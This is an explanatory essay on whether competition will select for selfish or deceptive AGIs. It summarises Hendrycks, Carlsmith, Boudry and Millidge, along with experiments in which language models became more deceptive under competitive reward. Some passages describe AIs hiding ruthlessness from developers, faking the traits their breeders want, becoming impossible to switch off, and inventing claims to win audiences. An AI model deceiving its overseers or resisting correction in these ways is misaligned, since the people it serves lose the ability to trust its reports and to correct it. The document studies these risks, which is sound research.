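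Carlsmith argues that much of what people fear from competition is instead negative-sum competition. Two states in an arms race, for example, may both prefer small arsenals but end up with large ones. A treaty with inspections can fix this because it gives each side something it wants. An adversary that loves weapons for their own sake has no reason to sign, so holding back to build trust makes sense only with the first kind of rival. He faults *Meditations on Moloch* for conflating the two cases. Most of Alexander's examples are negative-sum, so they support the case for agreements but are weak evidence on whether good values are a handicap.

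### Where copying could fail

Carlsmith worries mainly about waste. Any advantage that Locusts gain from burning galaxies could have a counterpart on Earth. A firm that wanted only market share might cut its prices until it made no profit. A rival that wanted profits to build a hospital could match those prices, but then it would have no profits to build it with.

Moral limits on conduct are harder to postpone. Suppose two AGIs bid for a contract and one bribes the buyer. An AGI that refuses to pay bribes can't make up for its disadvantage by waiting, because its rule applies to what it does today. Someone who judges acts only by their results could pay the bribe and do good later, and Carlsmith notes that the strategy-stealing assumption comes from people who think in roughly that way. But the rule may also bring in business, because buyers who have been cheated look for sellers who don't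 cheat.

A third difficulty arises when the most competitive method is itself harmful. If the quickest way to train a capable worker were to put a million copies through something like agony and keep the best one, a callous AGI would do it. A kind AGI could do the same only by causing what it most wants to prevent. If it weighs total suffering against total happiness, it might accept a little suffering now for much more good later, and the handicap would be small. If it regards torture as forbidden, the handicap might be large. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about politics. Free societies have done well for about a century, but few systems have been tried in that short time, and some untried form of tyranny might do better.

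A good AGI has to protect frail humans, a vulnerability that other agents may not share. It must keep the air breathable and the cities safe, while a rival can put its factories anywhere and threaten the cities. The cost of feeding and housing people would become trivial in a fast-growing economy, but the threat to them would not shrink in the same way, because an attacker would need to succeed only once.

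Some values may spread more easily through persuasion than others. As Crawford fears, a creed that offers its followers certainty and an enemy could spread faster than one that asks them to care about strangers. A good agent could use the same propaganda techniques, unless it values honesty.

Careless agents may gain time over careful ones. If two companies have a new kind of AI worker, one might spend a year finding out whether the workers suffer while the other starts selling them immediately. The second company need not have bad values, since its managers might be horrified if they looked into the matter. Its advantage depends on how often rushing leads to disaster for the company that rushes.

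The last item on Carlsmith's list is indifference to drifting values. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the work of checking them. People debate this possibility separately because it would save work in every new generation.

Someone in Carlsmith's audience objected that bad agents could have several of these handicaps too. A cruel AGI might also have rules it will not break, or weak creatures it wants to protect. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that his method is slightly unfair, because he can search every possible set of values for one with an edge over good ones. It would be very surprising if no such set existed. But good agents only have to match the rivals that somebody builds or that selection produces, a much smaller group. He also doubts that competitive strength has a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. He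 still expects some pull towards the Locusts, because people and organizations that come to want money or power for its own sake may outdo those that treat it as a means.

Some premises in this dispute are conceptual, meaning they follow from definitions or arithmetic. For example, an agent that wants waste gains nothing from an agreement to stop it. Of two investors with the same starting wealth and the same return, the one who spends less ends up richer. A rule against bribery forbids a bribe however much good the money would do later. Whether a good agent must have such rules is also a conceptual question, but one for ethics.

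How large the handicaps are is an empirical question. It depends on how much speed AGIs can gain by being wasteful, whether cheaters still prosper once others know they cheat, whether painful training works better than painless training, and how well an AGI can defend a city. In his talk, Carlsmith shows that the strategy-stealing assumption could be false in several ways, but he doesn't estimate these factors or show whether good agents would lose 1% or 99% of the future as a result.

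### Whether values and competition will come apart

An agent that waits a thousand years before spending has to keep the same values throughout, and so do its successors. "Will Values and Competition Decouple?" discusses this condition. Values and competition are coupled as long as competition affects which values exist. If they decouple, the values that exist at that moment shape the rest of history.

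According to the patience argument, an agent's values need not affect how well it competes. Sophisticated agents notice when acting on their values now would weaken their position later, so they copy the strategies of tougher rivals and afterwards use their resources for what they value. Competition then no longer changes what anyone wants.

The argument that good values are a handicap is that they make it harder to create successors. An agent with particular aims must check that each new version of itself shares them, which may be very hard if the new design is radically different. An agent that is happy for any successor to hold power can adopt the new design immediately. The essay compares the careful agent to deeply religious people who avoid learning things that might disturb their faith, and to people who donate to charity while young because they fear they will stop wanting to. Such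 commitments can get in the way of gaining knowledge and power. Countries with colonies took the opposite risk. Many of their colonies broke away, but some became so influential that they also spread their parent countries' influence.

Complete indifference would not win either, because an agent whose successors have nothing in common with it has not really passed anything on. The essay therefore predicts that selection would favour an intermediate degree of faithfulness. This would probably be lower where new territory or new technology offers quick gains, and higher where agents have already claimed everything. The essay acknowledges that this part is speculation.

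An AGI that spends 1% of its resources a year on checking its successors is like the investor who goes to concerts. After 100 years, its lineage has 37% as much as a careless lineage that started level with it. But if the careless lineage loses 2% of its members a year to changed values, only 13% of it still wants what its founder wanted. The careful lineage then has almost three times as many resources devoted to the original values, though most of the world's resources belong to agents whose values nobody chose.

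The outcome would be quite different if agents had to do the hard part of checking only once. A commenter on the essay expected this, arguing that an AI able to take stars apart could work out how to align successors in general, after which each check would take negligible computing power. It would also need few successors before it reached a design that reliably preserved its goals. The author replied that the difficulty might grow with the power of the minds involved, so that a superintelligence could easily align a human-level AI and still struggle with another superintelligence. He added that much selection could happen before the theory of alignment was complete. Neither has evidence about minds of that kind. The commenter's view seems more likely for a mature technology that has stopped changing, and the author's for the period of rapid invention before that.

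Other writers hope that AGIs will keep their goals in a separate component and leave it unchanged while they improve everything else. The author doubts this, because current AI systems have no such component, and a part labelled "goals" might not be what determines behaviour. He also points out that the most powerful human societies are not those that police their members' beliefs most strictly. That is weak evidence about AGIs, because they could inspect one another's code, whereas a government cannot read its citizens' minds.

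He gives continued coupling a probability of more than 30% and thinks it would be both good and bad. It would defeat any plan to build an AGI that competes on humanity's behalf for ages and then hands over what it has gained, since its loyalty would have to survive an immense number of changes. It would also work against an AGI that wanted only to make paperclips, because protecting that goal would take just as many resources. The survivors would be something like an alien species, with values that had developed through competition as ours did. He guesses, without a calculation, that their future would be worth about 10% as much as one that humans controlled.

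### What a world of power-maximizers might contain

Even if power-maximizers prevailed, their world might be less bleak than Bostrom's empty society. During his talk, Carlsmith came to regret using the word "locust" for these agents, since it makes them sound like pests. They would need to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit one another, so they would be extremely intelligent and keep learning. One listener suggested that a superintelligence could release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith thought this possible but doubted that a blight would last long against intelligent opponents.

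His best reason for hope is that consciousness might survive competition. If any agent that models the world, including itself, is conscious to some degree, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help an agent win. But if consciousness is a peculiarity of animal brains, competition might eliminate it as useless. He regards the question as open. It is partly conceptual, because people disagree about what would count as an answer, and partly factual, because it depends on which processes produce experience.

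He has less hope for the other things people value. Pleasure might survive if it is just what getting one's way feels like. He doubts that beauty is a by-product of good design, as some people think it is in a gazelle, because missiles and factories seem to be counterexamples. Cooperation may be advantageous, but he sees little in it for the weak. Continuing rivalry might at least produce a variety of creatures and strategies, making the world more like wild nature than an endless stack of paperclips.

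In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Millidge argued that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same Malthusian competition that produced all complex life. So competition can create things worth caring about. But that competition shaped mortal animals that lived in small groups and had to raise helpless children, and AGIs that copy themselves need not share any of those conditions.

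Another listener asked Carlsmith why he assumed competition wears away goodness, when firms in a market win by giving people what they want. He answered that markets serve those who have money. Agents without any experiences could trade staples for paperclips in a market that was very efficient by its own standards. Whether that market produced anything for conscious beings would depend on how much of the wealth they still owned. Carlsmith concludes that a world of unrestrained competition could plausibly be so bad that we should not simply let it happen.

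## Arguments from evolutionary biology

No one has observed AGIs competing over many generations, so both sides of the dispute turn to biology for evidence, since living things have competed for billions of years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, concludes that competition will probably make AIs selfish. Millidge concludes from the same history that competition can produce friendship, fairness and love.

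### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Natural selection acts on a population if its members vary, if later members tend to resemble earlier ones, and if some variants spread faster than others. The conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks also applies them to ideas, languages and web browsers. For example, users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

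He thinks AIs will meet all three conditions. They will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. One firm may tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. Later AIs will resemble earlier ones because developers adjust existing models, train new models to imitate old ones, and reuse designs and data. People will also adopt some AIs widely and abandon others. An AI can spread by being useful, by seeming more useful than it is, or by making itself so hard to remove from a company's operations that nobody dares switch it off.

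The argument's premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate the development of AI because competition weakens developers' safety measures. If both hold, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers could build altruistic AIs, but others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them. Hendrycks expects the pressure to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if many kinds exist, and if companies or countries compete hard. A generation of AIs might last only minutes, so millions or billions of generations could pass in one human lifetime.

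His evidence for the premise about selfishness comes from animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would lose out to the gene that makes them kill.

He supports the premise about competition with an example from the history of AI. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but nobody wrote its strategy and nobody can simply read it. Developers gave up transparency for better performance. This is a real example of competition eroding a safety property, but transparency is a property that few customers miss in a chess program. Many would object to an AI accountant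 that lied to them, if they found out.

Hendrycks also states the claim about values in its most extreme form. If AIs could edit their own code, some might change themselves to value fitness directly, and those that valued anything else would lose to them. He calls this "fitness convergence" and expects it to eliminate every other source of moral worth. But he treats any other value as self-destructive, overlooking the patient agents in Christiano's argument, which have other values but put off acting on them. Hendrycks does see limits to extremism. An AI that hoarded power and shared none with its offspring could die out, and one obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

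### Selfish genes and selfish agents

Hendrycks calls an AI's behavior selfish if it spreads the AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to. His definition includes many cases in which an AI takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed. It is broad enough to cover spreadsheet software that displaced bookkeepers, which makes the premise about selfishness easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming.

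In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2024 reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out the same looseness in how people talk about genes. Someone could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. This is not strictly false, but it does not mean that spaniels want to dominate anyone. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word "selfish" for an agent that wants to go on existing regardless of what its designers want. An AI that spreads by pleasing its users could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs, and it could be harmless.

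### Kindness that stops at other AIs

Animals sometimes act altruistically. For example, vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for group members that found none. Hendrycks therefore goes through the main explanations of altruism and asks whether each would make AIs kind to humans.

Some animals help others because they expect help in return, or because a good reputation attracts help. Hendrycks thinks AIs would have this reason to help humans only while humans had something to offer them. People often cooperate with one another, for example, but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them.

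Others help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping spreads if

r × B > C

where C is what the helper loses in expected offspring, B is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so helping pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, so r would be about zero and no benefit could be large enough. Between exact copies of one AI, r would be 1. Kin selection would therefore make AIs generous to each other and give them no reason to care for people.

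Groups of cooperators tend to defeat groups of cheats. But once humans contributed nothing, a group of AIs alone would beat one that included humans. Competition between groups can also make animals harsher to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops without mercy.

Hendrycks doubts that we can count on sufficiently intelligent AIs to protect people by working out what is right. He argues that this would work only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them. An AI that wanted the greatest total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill anyone but do nothing else for them. Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, which people would have to create deliberately.

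This is a good argument against expecting AIs to be kind to humans by default, but a weaker one for thinking that kindness would disappear, because Hendrycks expects AIs to have reasons to cooperate with one another. A society of AIs that kept their promises and cared for their friends would preserve much of what people value, even if people had no place in it. He also argues that evolution would be bad for AIs. In a population of altruists, a few exploiters do better than everyone else, so universal altruism rarely lasts, and arms races use up resources without making anyone safer.

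Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, is more optimistic about AIs because agents lose less by sharing as they grow richer. Suppose that the benefit of food rises with the logarithm of the number of meals. A forager with ten meals who gives one away loses about 0.11 units of benefit, while a neighbour who goes from one meal to two gains 0.69. Sharing is worthwhile if there is more than about a 15% chance that the neighbour will one day do the same in return. Vallstrom's evidence from people is mixed. In one study wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, but in experiments where one player divides a sum freely, players give away a smaller share of larger sums. The argument for sharing also depends on the neighbour possibly having ten meals next time, and Hendrycks expects that humans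 will not meet this condition.

### What users choose to copy

Hendrycks argues in words, without modeling the process. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the stakes called for a model. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for one with two features that he thinks will matter at least in the early days of AI. First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people do not want ruthless assistants. Second, people can give AIs contracts that reward good work.

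Hendrycks mentions an equation that could serve as a starting point. The geneticist George Price showed that the average value of any trait z changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average number, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an original and its copies. The first term measures selection, the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how the trait changes during copying. Developers can influence both, by choosing which AIs to copy and by changing the copies.

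Suppose that 10% of AIs are ruthless and that users make 12 copies of each ruthless AI for every 10 copies of a scrupulous one. After one generation, the ruthless share is 11.8%. If developers find and correct 5% of the ruthless copies each generation, the share levels off at 70%. If they correct 15%, it stays at 10%, and if they correct more than one in six, ruthless AIs eventually disappear. Correction could be unnecessary if Cowen is right about users. If users made only 9 copies of a ruthless AI for every 10 of a scrupulous one, the ruthless share would shrink without correction.

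The numbers are invented, but the example shows what the two men disagree about. Hendrycks doubts that people can tell what they are choosing. Training rewards an AI for answers that people believe, and once it knows more than they do, it can sometimes earn more reward by telling them what they expect to hear. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise afterwards. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, partly because aggressive people behave well when someone might catch them. So developers might correct most of the ruthless AIs they found and still base later AIs on the ones that hid their ruthlessness best.

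Cowen's contracts would also work only up to a point. If an agent does not mind risk, an employer can in theory get the best possible result from it, for example by charging it a fixed fee and letting it keep the profit. An agent that dislikes risk would work less hard, but people would stop investing in AIs that did no work at all. These arrangements depend on the AI wanting something that people can give or withhold, owning something it could lose if a venture fails, and being unable to take what it wants without a contract.

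### Breeders and their animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think we can infer very little from this about which traits will spread. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate in separate lines of descent, and nobody decides which variants survive. In AI development, by contrast, engineers often make large changes on purpose, companies borrow one another's ideas so that lines of descent mix, and people decide which systems to release.

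Dogs show why this last difference matters. They vary, inherit traits from their parents, and differ in how many offspring they leave, so all three conditions hold. But breeders have favoured meek and obedient dogs, and a dog that attacks a person usually dies or never breeds. Thousands of years of this selection have made most dogs friendlier to people than wolves are. Biologists generally call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction.

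By this test, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AIs domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release or retire. They warn that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AIs to kill.

Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine* that competition between companies need not stop people from selecting AI systems for safe traits, as breeders do with animals. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. Nuclear power also became safer, he says, partly because of public fear. He adds that even rival governments want weapons that hit the enemy and would not want one that attacked its makers.

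These examples are most convincing where the buyer bears the danger and can see it. Passengers die in a crash, so airlines that crash lose customers. Buyers have less reason to avoid a product that harms somebody else, and little chance to avoid a danger that shows up only years later. Hendrycks makes a related objection to comparing AI developers to breeders who choose freely. He thinks people in charge of AI often make the choices competition forces on them, so nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

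Even a breeder with full control over AIs might not preserve what people value. The domestication argument answers the fear that AIs will become selfish and dominant, but not Bostrom's fear of tireless workers who never play, because employers could breed such workers on purpose. Boudry illustrates perfect domestication with a comic scene by the novelist Douglas Adams, in which a cow bred to want to be eaten recommends cuts of its own body to diners. Boudry thinks developers should perhaps aim for similar submissiveness, so that no AI resists being switched off. Such AIs would pose little threat to their owners, but they would have only the values their owners had paid for.

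### From the farm to the wild

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, without a human breeder, selection would favour AIs that survived and spread by any means available. This could happen if AIs copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, because they could then begin to compete for computing time and money. In terms of Price's equation, people would no longer influence which AIs left more copies or how the copies differed from the originals. Boudry's favourite warning is a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled park fight over a factory and the winners use it to build more of their kind.

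Boudry and Friederich see this as a possible accident and doubt that ordinary commercial competition would lead to it. Hendrycks fears that an AI could learn which traits its breeders want and fake them to avoid being weeded out. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would deceive its breeders to protect itself only if it was already selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Natural selection could produce such deception only if it built up over many generations without any developer noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

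The reply is sound but incomplete, because the first slightly selfish AI could have come about for other reasons, such as a mistake in training. Selection would then only have to preserve that selfishness. Boudry and Friederich recognize other routes to a deceptive AI but set them aside because they are not Darwinian.

If AIs escaped their breeders, blind selection would also not necessarily return, because intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution by choosing which features to keep in their successors. This is the biggest gap in the analogy with nature, since lions can't plan their evolution. AIs could use that foresight to protect their values or to make themselves more ruthless, and lion biology is little help in predicting which they would choose.

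In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They write in the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, that such systems may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In either setting, success for an AI could mean that people or programs reuse, adjust, copy or recombine it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

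Some evolutionary biologists expect AIs to evolve faster than organisms. An AI could pass on whatever it had learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could also improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. Similarly, a language model might work out which abilities it needed to survive, then find code that supplied them.

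The ability to copy from anywhere speeds up evolution, but it also weakens the analogy behind the warning. Boudry and Friederich point out that selection is weaker when lineages mix freely, because a useful trait no longer stays in the lineage that produced it. A kind AI could copy a ruthless rival's best engineering without becoming its descendant, much as the strategy-stealing assumption requires.

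Boudry replied to the biologists in PNAS in July, under the title "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", according to prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he complains that AI researchers neglect natural selection. Many of them worry instead that an agent with almost any goal would seek survival and power as a means to that goal. Boudry thinks this worry rests on doubtful assumptions about how intelligence relates to motives, whereas selection has already produced selfish creatures and would work just as well in computers. So he and the biologists agree that AIs reproducing on their own would be dangerous, and differ mainly over how close that is.

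### Why plankton stay diverse

Hendrycks draws on lions and parasites, while Millidge began his December 2025 talk with plankton. Plankton live close to the Malthusian limit, with little surplus, and compete for sunlight in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere. There is still an enormous variety of them, even though one species should have replaced the rest long ago if harsh competition always made everyone alike.

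Millidge argues that no organism can excel at everything, because one that spends energy on speed has less left for armour. Millidge also argues that returns to any one ability tend to diminish, and that each new species creates opportunities for others, including its predators.

He puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy loses its edge as it spreads. A successful species becomes the best target for parasites and predators, and its rivals evolve to counter it. Suppose cheats grow ten percentage points faster than honest traders when almost everyone is honest, but this edge shrinks by 0.2 points for every percentage point of the population they gain. The edge reaches zero when cheats are half the population, and neither type can then displace the other. If the edge had stayed constant, cheats would have grown to almost 100% of the population.

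The diversity of plankton is a good objection to the picture of a single type of power-maximizer spreading until nothing else is left. A strategy that everyone uses is easy to plan against, and AGIs that can plan could probably exploit it faster than plankton do. The objection is less reassuring about values, because selection can preserve variety without preserving what we care about. Millidge says that plankton presumably have no values, and the ocean would look just as diverse to a biologist if every species in it were unconscious. A world of AGIs could likewise contain thousands of kinds of specialized trader, thief and soldier, but no music or compassion.

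### How competition made human kindness

Millidge's other example is human values, which he traces to the same harsh competition. Individuals who form a group can defeat those who fight alone, so cooperation is often the best way to compete. Friendship and love hold groups together, anger and envy help people punish those who cheat or grow too powerful, and curiosity helps them learn. He sees versions of many of these drives in pets and other animals, and therefore expects AIs could arrive at similar ones independently. People then turned the drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, and passed these on as culture. AIs that learn from human writing would start with a good grasp of these ideas.

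He also rejects the view that people owe their best qualities to periods of plenty, when competition eased. He argues that plenty mostly lets traits drift at random, and that most random changes produce nothing anyone would value.

The account is convincing for traits that benefit the people who have them, such as loyalty to allies or anger at cheats. It explains less well why people care for animals that cannot return the favor, or leave money to strangers. These may be side effects of instincts that evolved for small groups, and stronger competition might remove them. The competition that produced human friendship also produced lions that kill cubs and cuckoos that leave their young for others to raise. Kindness can evolve under harsh selection, but whether it does depends on the circumstances, which Millidge tries to identify.

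| Condition | How it supports human-like values | What could remove it among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can unite against a bully | One agent becomes stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides profit from dealing fairly | Agents obsessed with a single goal have little to trade |
| A risk of cheating | Many values exist to deter or punish it | Agents read each other's minds, so cheating becomes impossible |
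| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer later for what they did | Probably nothing, since AIs could have better memories |
| Good communication | Large groups can reach agreements | Probably nothing, since AIs could share thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | Agents calculate exactly when stealing pays |

A standard game shows why equality matters. Two agents each gain 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Suppose that a cheated partner never cooperates again. Cheating then brings 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, whereas cooperating brings 3 every time. With a probability p of meeting again after each round, cooperation pays if

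3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p)

which holds when p is at least one half. Now make one agent so strong that it can still take 4 points per round after its partner has stopped cooperating. It does better by cheating however often they meet, because the weaker side's only punishment leaves it richer than cooperation would.

Millidge and Hendrycks both expect cooperation among agents of similar strength, but humans facing AGIs would be the weaker side in this game, so the two agree more than their conclusions suggest. Millidge stresses that being stronger than any other agent is very different from being stronger than all of them together, and hopes that a majority of decent AIs would unite against a dangerous one. Like Hall's mutual policing, this would protect humans only if the majority already cared about them. Researchers can test some of these conditions on a small scale with today's language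 models.

Two entries in the table describe ways a civilization of AIs could be peaceful and well run without some human values. If AIs could inspect one another so well that nobody could cheat, they might cooperate better than people ever have, without needing honesty as a virtue. If they could calculate the consequences of each act, they might never steal and yet have no rule against stealing. Millidge is unsure whether to regret the loss of values that people needed because they could not inspect one another or predict consequences so well. Losing honesty as a virtue would matter greatly to someone who values it as part of a person's character, but not to someone who values it only because it prevents harm.

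### When competitors merge

Competition among many AGIs might also end because they stop being separate. Millidge compares the problem of keeping many agents united to that of a pharaoh whose generals may rebel and whose officials may keep the taxes. Such disloyalty has limited the size of every empire. An AI could send out copies of itself and stay in close contact with them, so it might grow far beyond those limits. Minds that shared their thoughts directly might eventually join into one, as single cells once joined to form animals.

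Biologists speak of a major transition when units that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. In another PNAS paper, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg and a colleague consider whether humans and AI could undergo one together. heise online's *Research* quotes him as saying that such a change would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening". He grants that the parts often lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, but notes that these transitions also produced more complex and stable forms of organization, such as insect societies.

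A stable society would not necessarily preserve human values. Sterile worker ants lead stable lives, but they forage, guard the queen and feed the larvae without ever having offspring of their own. Insect societies have little competition among their members because those members have lost most of their independence.

Millidge is more hopeful about what a merged mind would want. He argues that minds that do not care about paperclips would have no reason to join one that does, so a growing union would have to offer values that many kinds of mind could share. He thinks liberal societies grew this way, by letting people with different beliefs work together. But a union has to appeal only to the members it wants. Cells could form animals without benefiting the bacteria that stayed outside, and a union of AGIs would need to attract humans only if humans still had something it lacked.

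## Experiments in which AI models compete

Biology suggests what competition might do to AIs, but researchers can also run experiments in which language models compete. These are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, bargain and play games. The experiments are too small and short to reproduce the future that Bostrom or Hendrycks describes, but they test parts of the argument, especially whether rewarding success makes models less honest or less cooperative.

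### Training on an audience's approval

The best-known experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), takes its name from Alexander's essay. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to stay faithful to the source material. A model wrote two versions of each message, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 members of the public who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a second form of training, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

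They measured success by having each trained model compete against its untrained version, so a score above 50% is a gain. To measure dishonesty, they had GPT-4o check every message. For sales pitches, it judged whether the text recommended or excused conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading. For campaign statements and posts, it looked for numbers that did not appear in the source, so a false claim without a number would pass. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, which counts as disinformation under this test.

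The table gives the results for the second form of training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged as dishonest before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
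| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou summarize their findings in more striking terms: a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the increases in dishonesty are relative to a low starting level, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The first two pairs of figures also mix results from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales was trained only on winning pitches, and its deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, not 14.0%. In the elections, Llama gained the 4.9 points, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen.

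Measuring such small differences requires a very accurate checker. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgment on 100 messages, 20 per measure, and found good agreement on most measures. But 20 messages are too few to establish accuracy to within a percentage point, and the whole change in sales was smaller than that.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat the untrained versions in every case. Misrepresentation in sales rose every time, as did populist rhetoric, which they also count as bad behaviour. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of four cases. Across all their measures, bad behaviour rose in 18 of 20 cases with the first audience and 13 of 20 with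 the second. A model could therefore become more popular without inventing more figures, as Llama did on social media.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing its version in 520 of 925 comparisons. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, but nobody in the experiment received the goods, so no customer could return the watch. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented details because they can draw on outside knowledge.

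A later study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), found almost no effect from 50 steps of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding its successes. The rate of deception rose by 2 percentage points when the reward favoured business results and fell by 2 points when it favoured honesty, but neither change was statistically clear. This suggests that a commercial reward won't always make a model noticeably less honest, though 50 steps is little training, so the result does not refute El and Zou.

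### Whether lying pays

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evolving Deception*, concluding that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 50 bidding scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and schedule, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. After a contest, a bidder could reflect and rewrite its own instructions. When the instructions permitted deception, this process raised the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more lies.

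Before revising anything, and without permission to deceive, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. The "evolution" consisted of one revision, a limit Ying and colleagues set to avoid confounding from long-term drift. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to lie more successfully from a single contest, but it cannot show that liars would displace honest bidders, because it contains no population in which one type could replace another. The rules also protected liars, since an auditor who knew the truth recorded every falsehood but never told the client.

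Misconduct did worse in markets that punished it. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models chose which memes to back, and the market removed some of the harmful ones at random. The prompt disclosed this risk, and a harmful meme was always the worse bet on average. Agents under pressure to survive still chose harmful memes, but more ethical agents tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.37). Pressure also made the models less likely to acknowledge harm. They judged 81 of 92 memes harmful outside the market, but acknowledged the harm of only 49 of the same memes inside it.

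These results show models behaving badly under pressure, but they are also evidence against the idea that good values are a handicap. If the market had copied its most successful agents, it would have tended to copy the ethical ones. The same kind of copying might also have favored ethical agents in *Business Arena* (2026), in which 15 leading models ran simulated businesses. The best model ended with a mean net worth of $188,488 and the worst with $20,856, and 51% of all runs lost money. The weaker models' faults included breaking rules, leaving capital idle and setting prices poorly.

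In both cases, the designers decided how often the market would catch misconduct. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) varied the safeguards. Sellers in a simulated online shop faced higher fees, a price war or heavy debts. When reputation was the only safeguard, they deceived buyers about equally often under all three pressures. Warrants, by which sellers stand behind their claims, almost eliminated deception under higher fees or heavy debts, and sellers' profits were higher too. In the price war, however, deception was about as common with warrants as without them. This is the best evidence for the pessimists among the business simulations, because direct competition between sellers weakened a safeguard that had worked under the other pressures.

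### Agents that can starve

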